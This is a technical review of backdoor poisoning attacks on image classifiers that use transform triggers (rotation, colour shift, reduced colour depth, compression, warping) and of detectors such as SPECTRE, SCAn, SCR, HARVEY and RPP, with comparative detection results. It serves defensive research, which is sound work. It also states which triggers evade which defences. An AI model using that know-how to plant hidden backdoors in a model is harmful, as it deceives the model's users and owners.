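Xu and colleagues compared a patch directly with rotation and translation, but for another type of defence. They tried to remove backdoors from trained traffic-sign models with two repair methods, MCR and NAD. MCR reduced the attack success rate of a *BadNets* patch to 0.14%, but left it at 62% for rotation and 64% for translation. NAD reduced it to 0.21% for the patch and left it at 99.99% for both transforms. The transforms were clearly harder to remove than the patch, but the attacker in this experiment had also altered all the other images in the training set. It does not show whether a defender could have found the poisoned images.

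### Colour shifts

Jiang and colleagues tested spectral signatures on their uniform colour shift but did not measure a detection rate. They randomly selected 5,000 clean and 500 triggered images from each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and plotted histograms of the two groups' scores. The histograms overlapped with no clear gap, and the researchers concluded that the method was ineffective.

This evidence is weaker than it seems. Tran and colleagues also used 5,000 clean and 500 poisoned images, but theirs all had the same label. A class in CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images, so the 5,000 clean images in the CIFAR-100 test must have come from several classes. When a group contains several classes, its direction of greatest variation will probably separate one class from another, such as trees from motorcycles, and the scores will be of little use for detecting a trigger. The CIFAR-10 images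 could all have come from one class, but the paper does not say that they did.

The test also did not reproduce the situation a defender would face. The researchers' standard poisoning rate was 5%, or about 2,500 images in either dataset. In CIFAR-100, poisoned images would then make up about five sixths of the target class. Under the spectral signatures rule, the defender would have to remove 3,750 images from every class, more than any class contains. The method cannot be used at this rate because of the number of poisoned images, not their colour.

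Jiang and colleagues, citing the *WaNet* paper, attribute their result to how many neurons the trigger affects. They argue that a patch affects a few neurons and so gives poisoned images unusual scores, while a colour shift affects most neurons and leaves no visible difference. But spectral signatures does not need the trigger to affect only a few neurons, because the direction it finds can combine all of them. A change spread over the whole representation would still stand out if it was large and similar for every poisoned image, but the researchers did not measure whether the colour shift's effect met those conditions.

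Their other evidence on this point is mixed. They used LIME, a tool that highlights the parts of an image that contribute to a prediction, and found that the model relied on the object in a clean image but on the whole picture in a triggered one. This suggests that the model processes the two differently. Grad-CAM, another highlighting tool, produced similar heatmaps for both, centred on the middle of the picture. Both results come from a few example images, so neither shows whether the poisoned images form a separate group.

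### Reduced colour depth

Wang and colleagues report that *BppAttack* is also robust against spectral signatures, with details in their supplementary material. The main paper gives no detection rate and does not test activation clustering.

Even a precise figure would be hard to apply to ordinary data poisoning. The attacker in *BppAttack* controls the training, so the victim may never see the poisoned images. The special training procedure also changes how the backdoor appears in the model. Neural Cleanse detected the backdoor in a CIFAR-10 model that Wang and colleagues trained without this procedure, but not in one trained with it. Images with reduced colour depth might also be easier to find if the defender did the training, though the paper does not test this.

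Wang and colleagues acknowledge that other defences could work, including checking the distribution of activations or the colour depth itself. A defender who suspected this trigger could count the different colour values in each image, but this would also flag clean images with reduced colour depth.

### Attacks tested only against other defences

The remaining papers focus on defences that examine a trained model or its inputs. A common one is fine-pruning, which removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean images, on the assumption that the backdoor depends on them. The table shows what each paper tested.

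| Trigger | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | Other defences tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation (Wu and colleagues) | Detection rates | Detection rates | Neural Cleanse, STRIP, random rotation |
| Colour shift (Jiang and colleagues) | Histograms of scores | None in the main paper | Neural Cleanse, STRIP, fine-pruning, Grad-CAM, image preprocessing |
| Reduced colour depth (Wang and colleagues) | In the supplement | None in the main paper | Neural Cleanse, STRIP, fine-pruning, Grad-CAM |
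| Compression (Yang and colleagues) | Not tested | Not tested | Neural Cleanse, STRIP, fine-pruning, Grad-CAM |
| Image variance (Liu and colleagues) | Not among the defences tested | Not among the defences tested | Neural Cleanse, fine-pruning, image augmentation, distillation |
| Rotation and translation with cover images (Xu and colleagues) | Not tested | Not tested | Neural Cleanse, SentiNet, fine-tuning, pruning, MCR, NAD |

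The omission matters most for lossy compression, because the attacker in Yang and colleagues' paper only alters data, which is the situation activation clustering and spectral signatures were designed for. Yang and colleagues describe activation clustering in their review of earlier defences but did not try it on their own attack.

They do argue that compression activates neurons evenly, which would make the responses to clean and poisoned images indistinguishable. Their evidence is that the backdoor survived fine-pruning. But fine-pruning tests whether the backdoor depends on neurons that clean images seldom use. Both kinds of image could activate the same neurons in different patterns, which a method based on representations might detect.

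Results from Neural Cleanse can't replace the missing test either. Neural Cleanse gives each model an anomaly score and flags models scoring above 2 as possibly backdoored. In the compression experiments, it missed all four backdoored models, which scored below 2, and falsely flagged the clean traffic-sign model, which scored 2.31. But Neural Cleanse looks for a small pattern that changes the model's prediction, and compression is not such a pattern, whereas activation clustering and spectral signatures make no assumption about the trigger's shape.

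The paper on image variance also tests a different defense, distillation, in which the defender trains a "teacher" model on the suspect dataset, then uses the teacher's predictions to train a "student" model on a trusted one. The student is not trained on any poisoned images, so it should not learn the backdoor. This worked against *WaNet*, whose attack success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 98.6% to 2.9% when the teacher and student had the same design.

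The variance backdoor's attack success rate fell only from 99.7% to 99.5%. Liu and colleagues explain that the trusted dataset also contains high-variance images, which the teacher assigns to the target class, so the student learns the backdoor from unaltered photographs. On traffic signs, the attack success rate fell from 96.2% to 85.3% in the same test, but rose to 100% when the student had a different design from the teacher. A defender who replaces the suspect images with trusted ones can therefore still pass on this backdoor if the teacher provides the labels.

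## How do later detectors look for poisoned images?

Activation clustering and spectral signatures both struggle when clean images of a class differ from each other about as much as they differ from the poisoned ones. Later detectors try to solve this problem in two ways. Some model the normal variation among clean images more carefully, then rescale or subtract it before looking for a second group. Others focus less on where the representations lie and more on how the model learns or how its predictions respond to a disturbance.

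### Rescaling the representations: SPECTRE

Spectral signatures scores images along the direction in which their class varies most, which may have nothing to do with the trigger. The method in *SPECTRE* first rescales the representations so that clean images vary equally in every direction, a step called whitening. The defender estimates the average μ and covariance Σ of the clean images and replaces each representation *h* with

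Σ^(−1/2) (*h* − μ).

In the earlier example, the class had a variance of 4 from its backgrounds and 2.71 along the line towards the poisoned images, where natural variation accounted for 1 of the 2.71. Whitening reduces the background variance to 1 and leaves the variance along the other line at 2.71, so the class now varies most in the direction of the poisoned images.

The defender has to estimate Σ from a class that contains poisoned images. An ordinary estimate would include their contribution, so whitening with it would divide 4 by 4 and 2.71 by 2.71, and no direction would stand out. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) makes the same argument in general form: after ordinary whitening all directions are equivalent, so the top one is effectively random. SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimator, which limits how far a small share of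 bad points can move the result.

This estimator's guarantee holds if the clean representations follow a multidimensional bell curve and there are enough of them. The number needed grows with the square of the number of dimensions, and a CIFAR-10 class has only 5,000 images, each with a representation of 4,096 numbers. The defender therefore keeps only the *k* directions in which the class varies most, with *k* chosen by a separate algorithm. If *k* is too small, the defender may lose the trigger's direction, but if it is too large, the extra directions contain extreme values that mislead the estimator. Even 60 dimensions could make the method fail completely.

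The last step scores each whitened representation *h* as

τ = *h*ᵀ*Qh* / Tr(*Q*), with *Q* = exp(α(*S* − *I*) / (‖*S*‖ − 1)).

Here *S* is the covariance of the whitened class, ‖*S*‖ is its largest variance in any direction, *I* is the identity matrix and Tr(*Q*) is the sum of *Q*'s diagonal. The formula gives more weight to directions in which the class still varies more than clean images should. All directions count equally when α is 0, and the direction of largest variance gets a growing share of the weight as α increases. The researchers set α to 4.

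This compromise helps against an attacker who uses several triggers. In a two-way attack, half the poisoned images carry one coloured pixel and half carry another, and the attacker puts both pixels on the test images. With 250 poisoned images, 97 remained after removal when the score used only the top direction, 69 when it used all directions equally, and 30 when α was 4. With a single-pixel trigger and 500 poisoned images, 118, 3 and 0 remained under the same three scores, respectively.

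SPECTRE needs no clean reference set, but the defender must specify what fraction of the target class is poisoned, because the method removes 1.5 times that fraction. It removes images only from the class that an earlier step identified as the target, so it discards far fewer clean images than spectral signatures, which removes images from every class. If the earlier step identifies the wrong class, all the poisoned images stay in the data. When Yang and colleagues compared detectors, they provided SPECTRE with both the target class and the number of poisoned images, which a real defender would not know.

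Scoring several directions at once could also help with rotation, if images from different classes move in different directions when the model detects a tilt. But whitening cannot help when the natural variation lies along the trigger's direction. If leaning signs raise the variance of clean images in that direction from 1 to 4, whitening shrinks the distance between the clean and poisoned groups from 6 to 3. A robust estimator may also treat a few steeply tilted clean photographs as outliers, like the poisoned ones, and both would then score highly.

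### Comparing a class with the others: SCAn

SPECTRE estimates what is normal from the suspect class itself. The statistical contamination analyser (SCAn) of Tang and colleagues also uses other classes. It models each representation as a class identity plus a variation that has the same distribution in every class. Under this model, a clean class should need only one identity, while a poisoned class should need two.

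The defender trains a model on the suspect data and computes representations for the training images and a clean reference set. From the reference set, the defender estimates the covariance *S* of the normal variation. The rest of the procedure runs on each class of the training data:

1. Divide the images into two groups at random and estimate an identity for each, μ₁ and μ₂.
2. Compute the direction *S*⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂), which best separates the two groups, and reassign each image to the group on its side of the midpoint.
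3. Repeat both steps until the groups stop changing.
4. Calculate how much better two identities explain the class than one.

The measure in the last step is

*J* = Σ [(*r* − μ)ᵀ*S*⁻¹(*r* − μ) − (*r* − μⱼ)ᵀ*S*⁻¹(*r* − μⱼ)],

where *r* is an image's representation, μ the single identity for the whole class and μⱼ the identity of the image's group. Each term is a squared distance in units of normal variation, so *J* is large if the images lie much closer to their own group's centre than to a shared one.

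Two groups fit any class at least slightly better than one. SCAn therefore compares the values of *J* across classes, which provides the baseline that the silhouette score lacked. The defender adjusts each *J* for the number of dimensions, subtracts the median, and divides by a measure of the typical spread around it. A class is suspicious if the result exceeds about 7.4.

Tang and colleagues tested SCAn on their own attack, which uses cover images and had defeated activation clustering. On traffic signs, at a setting that caught 95% of the poisoned classes, SCAn wrongly flagged 0.15% of the clean classes, while activation clustering wrongly flagged 77.5%. These are percentages of whole classes, so they don't give the share of clean images that a defender would lose.

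The first of these experiments used a reference set equal to 10% of the data, but 0.3% was enough in a later one. SCAn also kept working when up to 17% of the reference images in each class were poisoned, whereas a few poisoned reference images were enough to defeat other defences.

Tang and colleagues estimate that SCAn needs about 50 poisoned images to work reliably when images arrive one at a time. It also depends on most classes being clean. With a reference set of 1% of the data, it began to miss poisoned classes when the attacker used eight or more triggers with different targets.

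The assumption that every class varies in the same way is harder to rely on when the trigger is an image transform. Tang and colleagues think it holds for faces and traffic signs, but it is less plausible for ordinary objects. Planes bank in flight and trucks seldom tilt, so a class of planes might split into two groups without any poisoning. Dividing by the normal variation also makes a tilt weaker evidence of poisoning when clean images differ more in tilt.

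If poisoned images are mislabeled, SCAn can still look for features of their original class, which may remain however the model processes the tilt. This signal is absent in clean-label poisoning, where the poisoned images have correct labels.

### Combinations of features: Beatrix and FLARE

Beatrix, a detector from 2023, compares which features are active together, whereas SPECTRE and SCAn compare the positions of representations. According to Yang and colleagues, Beatrix uses Gram matrices to find abnormal higher-order statistics, which describe combinations of features as well as the level of each. A Gram matrix contains, for each pair of features in a layer, the product of their activations summed over the positions in the image.

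Suppose a layer has one feature for octagonal outlines and another for the digits on speed-limit signs. A poisoned image might activate each at a normal level, but clean images would rarely activate both together. The defender computes the matrices for clean reference images of each class to learn which combinations are normal, then flags training images that deviate too far.

The reference set must therefore include the ordinary variation within the class. If none of the reference signs lean, a clean leaning sign may produce combinations that look abnormal. If many of them lean, the combination of a sign and a tilt is normal, so the detector can recognize a poisoned image only by the wrong object in it.

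FLARE uses activations from many layers, because a trigger may separate poisoned images at one layer and not at another. It then selects a set of features from these activations that separates the images into groups. FLARE doesn't need a clean reference set, but it works only if some combination of layers reveals the poisoned images as a group that stands out more than any natural one. A defender without clean images has little way to check whether the group it finds is poisoned or natural.

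### Rebuilding each image from clean ones: SCR

Yang and colleagues object that the earlier detectors describe how clean images vary across a class but don't remove that variation from individual images. For example, a photograph of a dark dog in snow may be far from the average dog image and still be normal. Their method, semantic counterfactual residualization (SCR), estimates what each image's representation would have been if the image were clean, then examines how the actual representation differs from that estimate.

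The defender trains an ordinary classifier on the suspect data and takes representations from one of its later layers, both for the training images and for a clean reference set. To rebuild a training image with representation *h*, the defender takes the clean references *c*ⱼ with the same label and looks for weights αⱼ that minimise

‖*h* − Σ αⱼ*c*ⱼ‖² + λ Σ αⱼ²,

where no weight may be negative and the weights must add up to 1. The first term makes the rebuilt version close to the original, and the second, controlled by λ, discourages the method from relying on just one or two references. The dark dog in snow might come out as 40% of one dark dog, 35% of a dog in snow and small amounts of several others.

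The residual is the difference between the original and the rebuilt version, *z* = *h* − Σ αⱼ*c*ⱼ. A large residual alone is weak evidence of poisoning, because a small reference set cannot cover everything a normal dog might look like. SCR looks for a shift that many images of the class share, as they should if the same trigger altered them all. It models the residuals of each class as a mixture of two bell curves with the same fixed spread, one centred on zero for clean images and the other centred on an unknown point *u* for images with a shared shift. A standard algorithm estimates *u* and the fraction of images that belong to each curve.

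Clean classes can have shared shifts too, so the defender next screens the classes by the strength of their shifts, which is the length of *u* divided by the square root of the number of dimensions. To score each class, the defender subtracts the median strength of all the classes from that class's strength and divides by the median distance from that median. The defender examines only the classes that score above 10 and keeps all the images in the others.

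For the remaining classes, each image receives the score

*s* = *z* · *u* / ‖*u*‖,

which is how far its residual extends along the shift. The clean references supply the threshold. The defender rebuilds each reference from the others, scores its residual in the same way, and calculates the average and standard deviation of these scores. With 30 references per class, the default threshold is about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. If the references represent the clean images well, about 1% of clean images should exceed it.

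Yang and colleagues tested the parts of the method by replacing them one at a time. The table shows the detection and false positive rates, each averaged over the attacks on each dataset. Tiny ImageNet contains small photographs of 200 kinds of objects.

| Version of SCR | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 99.7% / 2.0% | 99.9% / 0.4% | 99.8% / 0.2% |
| Average of all references instead of chosen weights | 90.5% / 0.6% | 77.5% / 0.0% | 44.4% / 0.0% |
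| Average of the five nearest references | 80.1% / 0.4% | 88.4% / 0.0% | 65.6% / 0.0% |
| Nearest reference only | 18.1% / 0.2% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Size of the residual instead of its direction | 70.2% / 0.7% | 16.0% / 0.0% | 25.5% / 0.0% |
| No screening of classes | 99.8% / 47.1% | 99.9% / 56.2% | 99.8% / 63.0% |

The last row shows that SCR depends heavily on choosing the right class. Without the screen, it removes about half of the clean data or more. Yang and colleagues explain that the method fits the direction of the shift to the inspected images, so it picks up accidental patterns that the references do not share. With the screen, SCR flagged nothing in the unpoisoned versions of the three datasets.

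Even when SCR's overall false positive rate is low, it can remove many clean images from one class. One of the attacks, BAAT, keeps the correct labels and uses a meaningful attribute of the image as the trigger. With 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, SCR found them all but also removed about 1,200 clean images, a false positive rate of 2.44%. In the run that Yang and colleagues illustrate, the screen flagged only the target class. If that was typical, nearly all the false positives came from the 4,500 clean images of that class, so SCR removed about 27% of them instead of the intended 1%.

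The retraining results fit this. Across the three datasets, models retrained after SCR were 2.3 to 3.6 percentage points less accurate on the target class than models retrained after removing exactly the poisoned images, although overall accuracy differed by less than half a point. The backdoor was gone, with average attack success below 1%.

The defender does not need to know the trigger, target class or poisoning rate, but must supply the references. Detection was worse with only three or five references per class, and the detection rate levelled off at around 30 per class. Screening also assumes that there is a single target class, or at least that most classes have no unusual shift.

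### What the clean references contain

The choice of those 30 photographs could determine whether the method detects a transform trigger. Suppose the trigger is a 20-degree rotation and several of the reference signs are tilted by about the same amount. The method can then give those signs large weights and rebuild much of the tilt in a poisoned image, leaving little in the residual. The weights cannot be negative, so a rotation well beyond any in the reference set should be harder to rebuild.

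If all the reference signs are upright, clean leaning signs also leave a residual. When many classes contain such signs, the shifts in all those classes become stronger, and the target class stands out less. If the target class still passes the screen, the clean images closest to the threshold will probably be those that lean most. Nobody has measured how often either of these problems occurs, because the SCR experiments include a warp and reduced colour depth but no rotation, uniform colour shift or compression trigger.

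The same concern applies to other methods that use clean images. Han and colleagues found that the spread of clean examples over the classes mattered more to their detector than the number of examples. Their result concerns classes, but a defender who expects transform triggers also has reason to include a range of angles, lighting and file formats. The defender can obtain trusted images by taking new photographs. But if these all come from one camera, they will share its colour balance and compression settings, and training images from other sources may look shifted by comparison.

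### Making everything but the backdoor hard to learn: confusion training

The methods so far train the model normally, let it learn the backdoor, and then look for traces. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, call this the post-hoc workflow and argue that it wastes the defender's main advantage, which is control over training. The traces may be weak when few images are poisoned, they vary between datasets, and an attacker can suppress them. The defender can instead use training to produce a model that responds differently to poisoned and clean images.

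Confusion training poisons the data a second time. The defender assigns random labels to a small set of clean images. Training alternates between batches of these images and batches of the suspect data, with much more weight on the randomly labeled images.

Suppose the suspect data link floppy ears to the label "dog". The mislabelled images pair floppy ears with "ship", "frog" and "truck", and they carry more weight in training, so the model learns no consistent label for floppy ears. None of them contains a red square, so nothing contradicts the link between a red square and "dog". After training, the model fails to predict the given labels of most clean images but still predicts those of the poisoned ones. The defender flags as suspect the images whose given labels the model still predicts.

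On CIFAR-10, Qi and colleagues used between 250 and 2,000 clean images, far too few to train an accurate classifier. They evaluated the method on 14 attacks and four datasets, one of which contains malware instead of images. The method does not require the defender to know the trigger, or the poisoned images to form a separate cluster in an ordinary model.

The method requires clean images without the trigger. This is easy to arrange when the trigger is a red square, but may be impossible when it is a natural transform. If some of the clean signs lean by 15 degrees, their random labels also contradict the rule that a tilt of 15 degrees means "speed limit". If the trigger is JPEG compression and all the clean images are JPEGs, every mislabelled image may weaken the backdoor. The method would be safer to use against a steep rotation or a second round of strong compression, because hardly any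 clean image would contain either.

Cover images would be another problem for confusion training, because they make the backdoor depend on the object as well as the trigger. Confusion training disrupts the features that identify the object, so it may also disrupt the backdoor.

### Learning the backdoor in order to remove it: HARVEY

Zhao and Wressnegger (*Two Sides of the Same Coin*, 2025) also train a model to specialise in the backdoor, but they use no clean images. Their method, HARVEY, relies on the observation that poisoned images are generally easier for models to learn than clean ones. Other defences had used this to train a model on images that seemed clean. Zhao and Wressnegger argue that poisoned images are easier to gather than clean ones, because most poisoned images are among those a model fits best.

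To measure how well the model has learned an image, HARVEY uses the reverse cross-entropy, which for an image *x* with label *y* simplifies to

*C*(1 − *p*(*y* | *x*)),

where *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives to the label and *C* is a constant. Unlike the usual training loss, this has a fixed maximum, so the defender can set the threshold at *C*/2 without knowing anything about the attack. In other words, the method suspects an image if the model gives its label a probability of more than one half.

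The method has four stages:

1. Train a model briefly on all the data. The half of the images with the lowest loss become the suspected set, and the rest are presumed clean.
2. Train a new reference model on the suspected set, then "unlearn" the presumed clean images by adjusting the weights to increase their loss. Use this model to divide the whole dataset again at the threshold, and continue with the half of the new suspected set that has the lowest loss. Repeat for several rounds.
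3. Return clean images that the last reference model wrongly suspects.
4. Train the final model from scratch on the images now presumed clean.

In the second stage, each round gives the reference model a purer set of poisoned images and makes it worse at the normal task. The division became stable after about ten rounds in the example Zhao and Wressnegger plotted. When they left out unlearning, clean images remained among the suspects, which lowered the final model's accuracy after a patch attack from 93.3% to 86.7%.

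The third stage restores clean images that were wrongly marked as suspect. After many rounds, the reference model is so biased towards the target class that it also fits most of that class's clean images. The first round's reference model still separates these from the poisoned images, so the defender computes each suspect's loss under that model and restores those with a high loss.

In one CIFAR-10 test with the *BadNets* patch, HARVEY found all 5,000 poisoned images. It also removed roughly 4,000 clean images, which made up about 44% of the images removed and 9% of the clean data. The final model was only half a percentage point less accurate than one trained without a defence, and the attack success rate was 0.56%. The whole procedure took 0.95 hours, compared with 0.52 for ordinary training.

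Most of Zhao and Wressnegger's main experiments use a poisoning rate of 10%. At that rate, poisoned images can make up as much as a fifth of the first suspected set. At a rate of 1%, they can make up at most 2% of it, so the first reference model would have far fewer examples of the backdoor to learn from.

The assumption that poisoned images are easy to learn could also fail when the trigger is a transform. It probably holds for stronger triggers, such as heavy compression or a large rotation. But with a tilt as small as 15 degrees, the model might take longer to learn the backdoor than the clearest clean photographs, and HARVEY would then start by collecting those photographs instead of the poisoned images.

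### Disturbing the model or the image: PSBD and RPP

The stability of a backdoored model's predictions may also help identify poisoned images. PSBD, published in 2025, uses dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's activations. Yang and colleagues report that it identifies suspicious images by how much the model's predictions for them shift as a result.

The defender passes each image through the network several times with different activations switched off, and looks for images whose prediction barely changes from the normal one. Clean reference images show how much change to expect. The reasoning is that the prediction for a clean image depends on many features, so losing some of them can easily move it to another class. When one strong signal determines the prediction, as the red square does, enough of that signal usually survives to keep the prediction the same.

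A rotation may be a weaker signal of this kind, so dropout might disturb the backdoor about as much as it disturbs normal recognition. Some clean images are also so easy to classify that their predictions should be stable under dropout even without a trigger.

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, disturb the image instead of the network. Their method, randomized probability perturbation, adds random noise ε to an image *x* and measures the largest change in any of the model's class probabilities **p**. The score is the average over many draws of the noise:

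Δ*P*(*x*) = E ‖**p**(*x*) − **p**(*x* + ε)‖∞.

Poisoned images should have low scores because attackers design triggers to survive small changes. The defender scores a clean calibration set and sets the threshold so that only a small, chosen share of these images score below it. This procedure, called conformal prediction, gives a probabilistic upper bound on the false positive rate, as long as the calibration images come from the same distribution as the clean training images. Lin and colleagues call the method certified because they also derive a condition under which it is certain to detect a poisoned image.

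RPP judges each image separately, so it does not need classes to be large or equal in size. In the RPP paper's test on handwritten digits with the *BadNets* patch, activation clustering found 61.8% of the poisoned images when the largest class was twice the size of the smallest, but only 0.1% when it was 200 times the size. Unequal classes are common in real data, including the traffic signs in the rotation experiments.

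The weak point is the assumption that noise leaves the trigger intact. This seems reasonable for rotation, which largely survived noise in Wu and colleagues' tests. But reducing colour depth changes the colour values so little that noise of a similar size could hide the rounding altogether, and a poisoned image might then score as high as a clean one. Noise also has less effect on high-contrast photographs, so a defender might flag many clean ones.

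*Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* describes a related, earlier test that multiplies every pixel by each whole number from 2 to 12 and counts how often the predicted class stays the same. Because pixel values have a maximum, this can make a patch vanish, and a dark object in a clean image can remain recognisable. The paper's own method searches for a mask that isolates the effective part of the trigger, and needs neither clean images nor a manual threshold. A mask suits a patch better than a colour shift or rotation, which has no separate location in the image, although the researchers also tested the method on warps.

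### Which activations the prediction depends on: AGPD

Activations record which features the network has found in an image, but not how much each one affects the output. The gradient of an output with respect to an activation measures this effect, which is how much the output would change if the activation changed slightly.

According to Yang and colleagues, AGPD, from 2025, uses the geometry of these gradients first to find suspicious classes and then to identify poisoned images within them. Two images could have similar activations even though the model bases its predictions on different parts of them. In an image of a dog with a red square, the output "dog" should be sensitive to the features of the square, while in an ordinary dog image it should be sensitive to the features of the ears and muzzle. The gradients for the two images would then point in different directions even if their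 representations overlapped.

This may let the method find triggers that produce no clear cluster, but it still depends on the model using different features for the backdoor and the normal task. If the model recognises a tilt from the same edges it uses to recognise the sign, clean and poisoned images may have similar gradients. The method could also flag a class by mistake if some of its clean photographs, such as planes seen from below, require different features from the rest. Like most of these detectors, AGPD uses clean references.

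### Signals and assumptions side by side

| Method | Signal | Clean reference set? | Assumption a transform trigger could break |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPECTRE | Unusual positions after whitening | No, but needs the poisoned share | Clean images vary little along the trigger's direction |
| SCAn | Two identities in one class | Yes | All classes vary in the same way |
| Beatrix | Unusual combinations of features | Yes | Clean images rarely show the same combinations |
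| FLARE | Groups in features from many layers | No | The clearest group is the poisoned one |
| SCR | Shared shift after rebuilding from clean images | Yes | Clean references cannot reproduce the trigger |
| Confusion training | Labels the model can still learn | Yes | Clean references do not contain the trigger |
| HARVEY | Images that are easiest to learn | No | Poisoned images are easier than clean ones |
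| PSBD | Predictions that survive dropout | Yes | The trigger is a strong signal of its own |
| RPP | Predictions that survive noise | Yes | Noise does not destroy the trigger |
| AGPD | Activations that determine the prediction | Yes | The backdoor uses different features from the normal task |

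## How do later detectors do against warped and colour-reduced images?

When Yang and colleagues introduced SCR, they compared it with eight other detectors on twelve attacks. Two of these attacks transform the whole image: WaNet, which warps it, and BppAttack, which reduces its colour depth. One of the eight detectors, SAM-Beatrix, is a variant of Beatrix that trains the model in a way that amplifies the backdoor's activations.

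The attacker in this comparison could alter only the data. In the original BppAttack experiments, the attacker also controlled the training, so it was unclear whether the poisoned images would work without that control. Yang and colleagues showed that they do. They kept only attacks that succeeded more than 80% of the time, and reducing colour depth met this threshold on all three datasets with 1% of the images poisoned.

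The table gives each detector's detection rate and then its false positive rate, averaged over ten runs, with the *BadNets* patch for comparison. "Wrong class" means SCAn failed to identify the poisoned class.

| Dataset | Detector | Patch | Reduced colour depth | Warp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PSBD | 100% / 11.3% | 96.8% / 22.8% | 99.0% / 22.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | SCAn | Wrong class | Wrong class | 90.0% / 0.0% |
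| CIFAR-10 | Beatrix | 62.4% / 3.9% | 98.4% / 4.1% | 58.4% / 4.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | FLARE | 7.0% / 0.2% | 2.0% / 9.8% | 1.4% / 9.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | AGPD | 70.8% / 0.0% | 97.0% / 0.0% | 99.2% / 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Confusion training | 95.2% / 4.0% | 0.0% / 1.6% | 96.8% / 3.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | SPECTRE | 94.8% / 0.1% | 98.0% / 0.0% | 53.6% / 2.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | SAM-Beatrix | 96.6% / 5.0% | 84.9% / 5.0% | 63.7% / 5.0% |
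| CIFAR-10 | SCR | 98.2% / 1.0% | 100% / 0.6% | 99.9% / 1.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | PSBD | 100% / 1.0% | 97.8% / 5.3% | 56.4% / 8.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | SCAn | 95.6% / 0.0% | 98.8% / 0.0% | 99.8% / 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Beatrix | 26.5% / 3.6% | 2.6% / 3.2% | 14.4% / 4.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | FLARE | 88.1% / 0.0% | 94.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 1.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | AGPD | 1.5% / 0.1% | 94.8% / 0.0% | 100% / 0.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Confusion training | 77.8% / 1.0% | 0.0% / 2.2% | 0.0% / 3.8% |
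| CIFAR-100 | SPECTRE | 82.8% / 0.9% | 93.0% / 0.1% | 27.2% / 0.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | SAM-Beatrix | 43.8% / 5.1% | 93.5% / 5.0% | 32.2% / 5.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | SCR | 99.4% / 0.5% | 100% / 0.3% | 99.6% / 0.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | PSBD | 93.8% / 11.5% | 96.6% / 3.6% | 4.3% / 2.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | SCAn | 99.8% / 0.0% | 99.8% / 0.0% | 98.2% / 0.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Beatrix | 99.9% / 51.5% | 99.9% / 5.4% | 5.8% / 6.1% |
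| Tiny ImageNet | FLARE | 100% / 0.0% | 99.4% / 0.0% | 0.1% / 0.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | AGPD | 99.7% / 0.3% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 83.4% / 0.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Confusion training | 100% / 0.7% | 99.1% / 0.8% | 99.6% / 0.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | SPECTRE | 50.8% / 0.5% | 82.0% / 0.2% | 67.9% / 0.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | SAM-Beatrix | 99.8% / 5.1% | 97.8% / 5.0% | 51.0% / 5.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | SCR | 100% / 0.1% | 100% / 0.1% | 99.7% / 0.0% |

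Yang and colleagues count a detection rate below 80% as a failure. By that standard, the eight other detectors failed in 15 of their 24 tests on warped images, 9 of 24 on patches and 6 of 24 on colour-reduced images. In the BppAttack study, people found reduced colour depth the hardest trigger to see, but most of these detectors caught it at least as easily as a patch.

### Is it the warp or the cover images?

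Poisoning rates differed between the tests. On CIFAR-10, the attacker poisoned 1% of the data in the patch and colour-depth tests but 5% in the warp test. On CIFAR-100, the rate was 5% for the patch and 1% for the other two. Tiny ImageNet gives the fairest comparison because the rate was 1% for all three.

On that dataset, PSBD, Beatrix, FLARE and SAM-Beatrix each caught more than 93% of the patched images and more than 93% of the colour-reduced ones, but their detection rates for warped images ranged from 0.1% to 51%.

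However, the difficulty may come from WaNet's cover images rather than its warp. Cover images made up another 2% of the dataset in this test. Yang and colleagues also tested TaCT and Adap-Blend, two attacks that use cover images but don't warp anything. On Tiny ImageNet, FLARE caught none of the poisoned images from either attack. PSBD caught 9% for TaCT and 3% for Adap-Blend, Beatrix 35% and 7%, and SAM-Beatrix 79% and 29%. The comparison is imperfect because the poisoning rates were lower, at 0.2% and 0.3%, but it suggests that cover images explain much of the difficulty. Testing a patch attack with the same numbers of poisoned and cover images as WaNet would help to separate the effect of the warp from that of the cover images.

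Two detectors, SCAn and AGPD, show the opposite pattern. Both caught at least 83% of the warped images on every dataset, but SCAn could not identify the class containing the patched images on CIFAR-10, and AGPD found only 1.5% of the patched images on CIFAR-100. So a trigger can be hard to detect for reasons other than resembling natural variation.

### Finding the right class

Many of the detection rates are close to 0% or 100%. One likely reason is that several detectors first select a class that looks poisoned and then examine only that class, so they miss every poisoned image if they select the wrong one.

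Confusion training seems to have searched the wrong class. Over ten runs on CIFAR-10, it flagged an average of about 770 clean images per run and none of the 500 colour-reduced ones. Flagging the same share of images at random would have caught about eight of the 500 in each run.

The type of network is a less likely explanation. Qi and colleagues, who introduced confusion training, found it unstable with VGG16 and DenseNet121, but Yang and colleagues used ResNet-18, which worked well in both studies. A shortage of clean images is also an unlikely cause. Yang and colleagues supplied 300 for CIFAR-10, and Qi and colleagues caught at least 84% of the poisoned images in every attack with 250.

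In two tests, FLARE wrongly flagged about as many clean images as one class contains. In the CIFAR-10 test with reduced colour depth, where each class has 5,000 clean images, it flagged roughly 4,840 clean images and 10 poisoned ones. In the CIFAR-100 test with the warp, where each class has 500, it flagged about 505 clean images and no poisoned ones. FLARE may therefore have mistaken an ordinary class for the poisoned group, or separated the target class correctly and then removed its clean images.

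### SPECTRE against random removal

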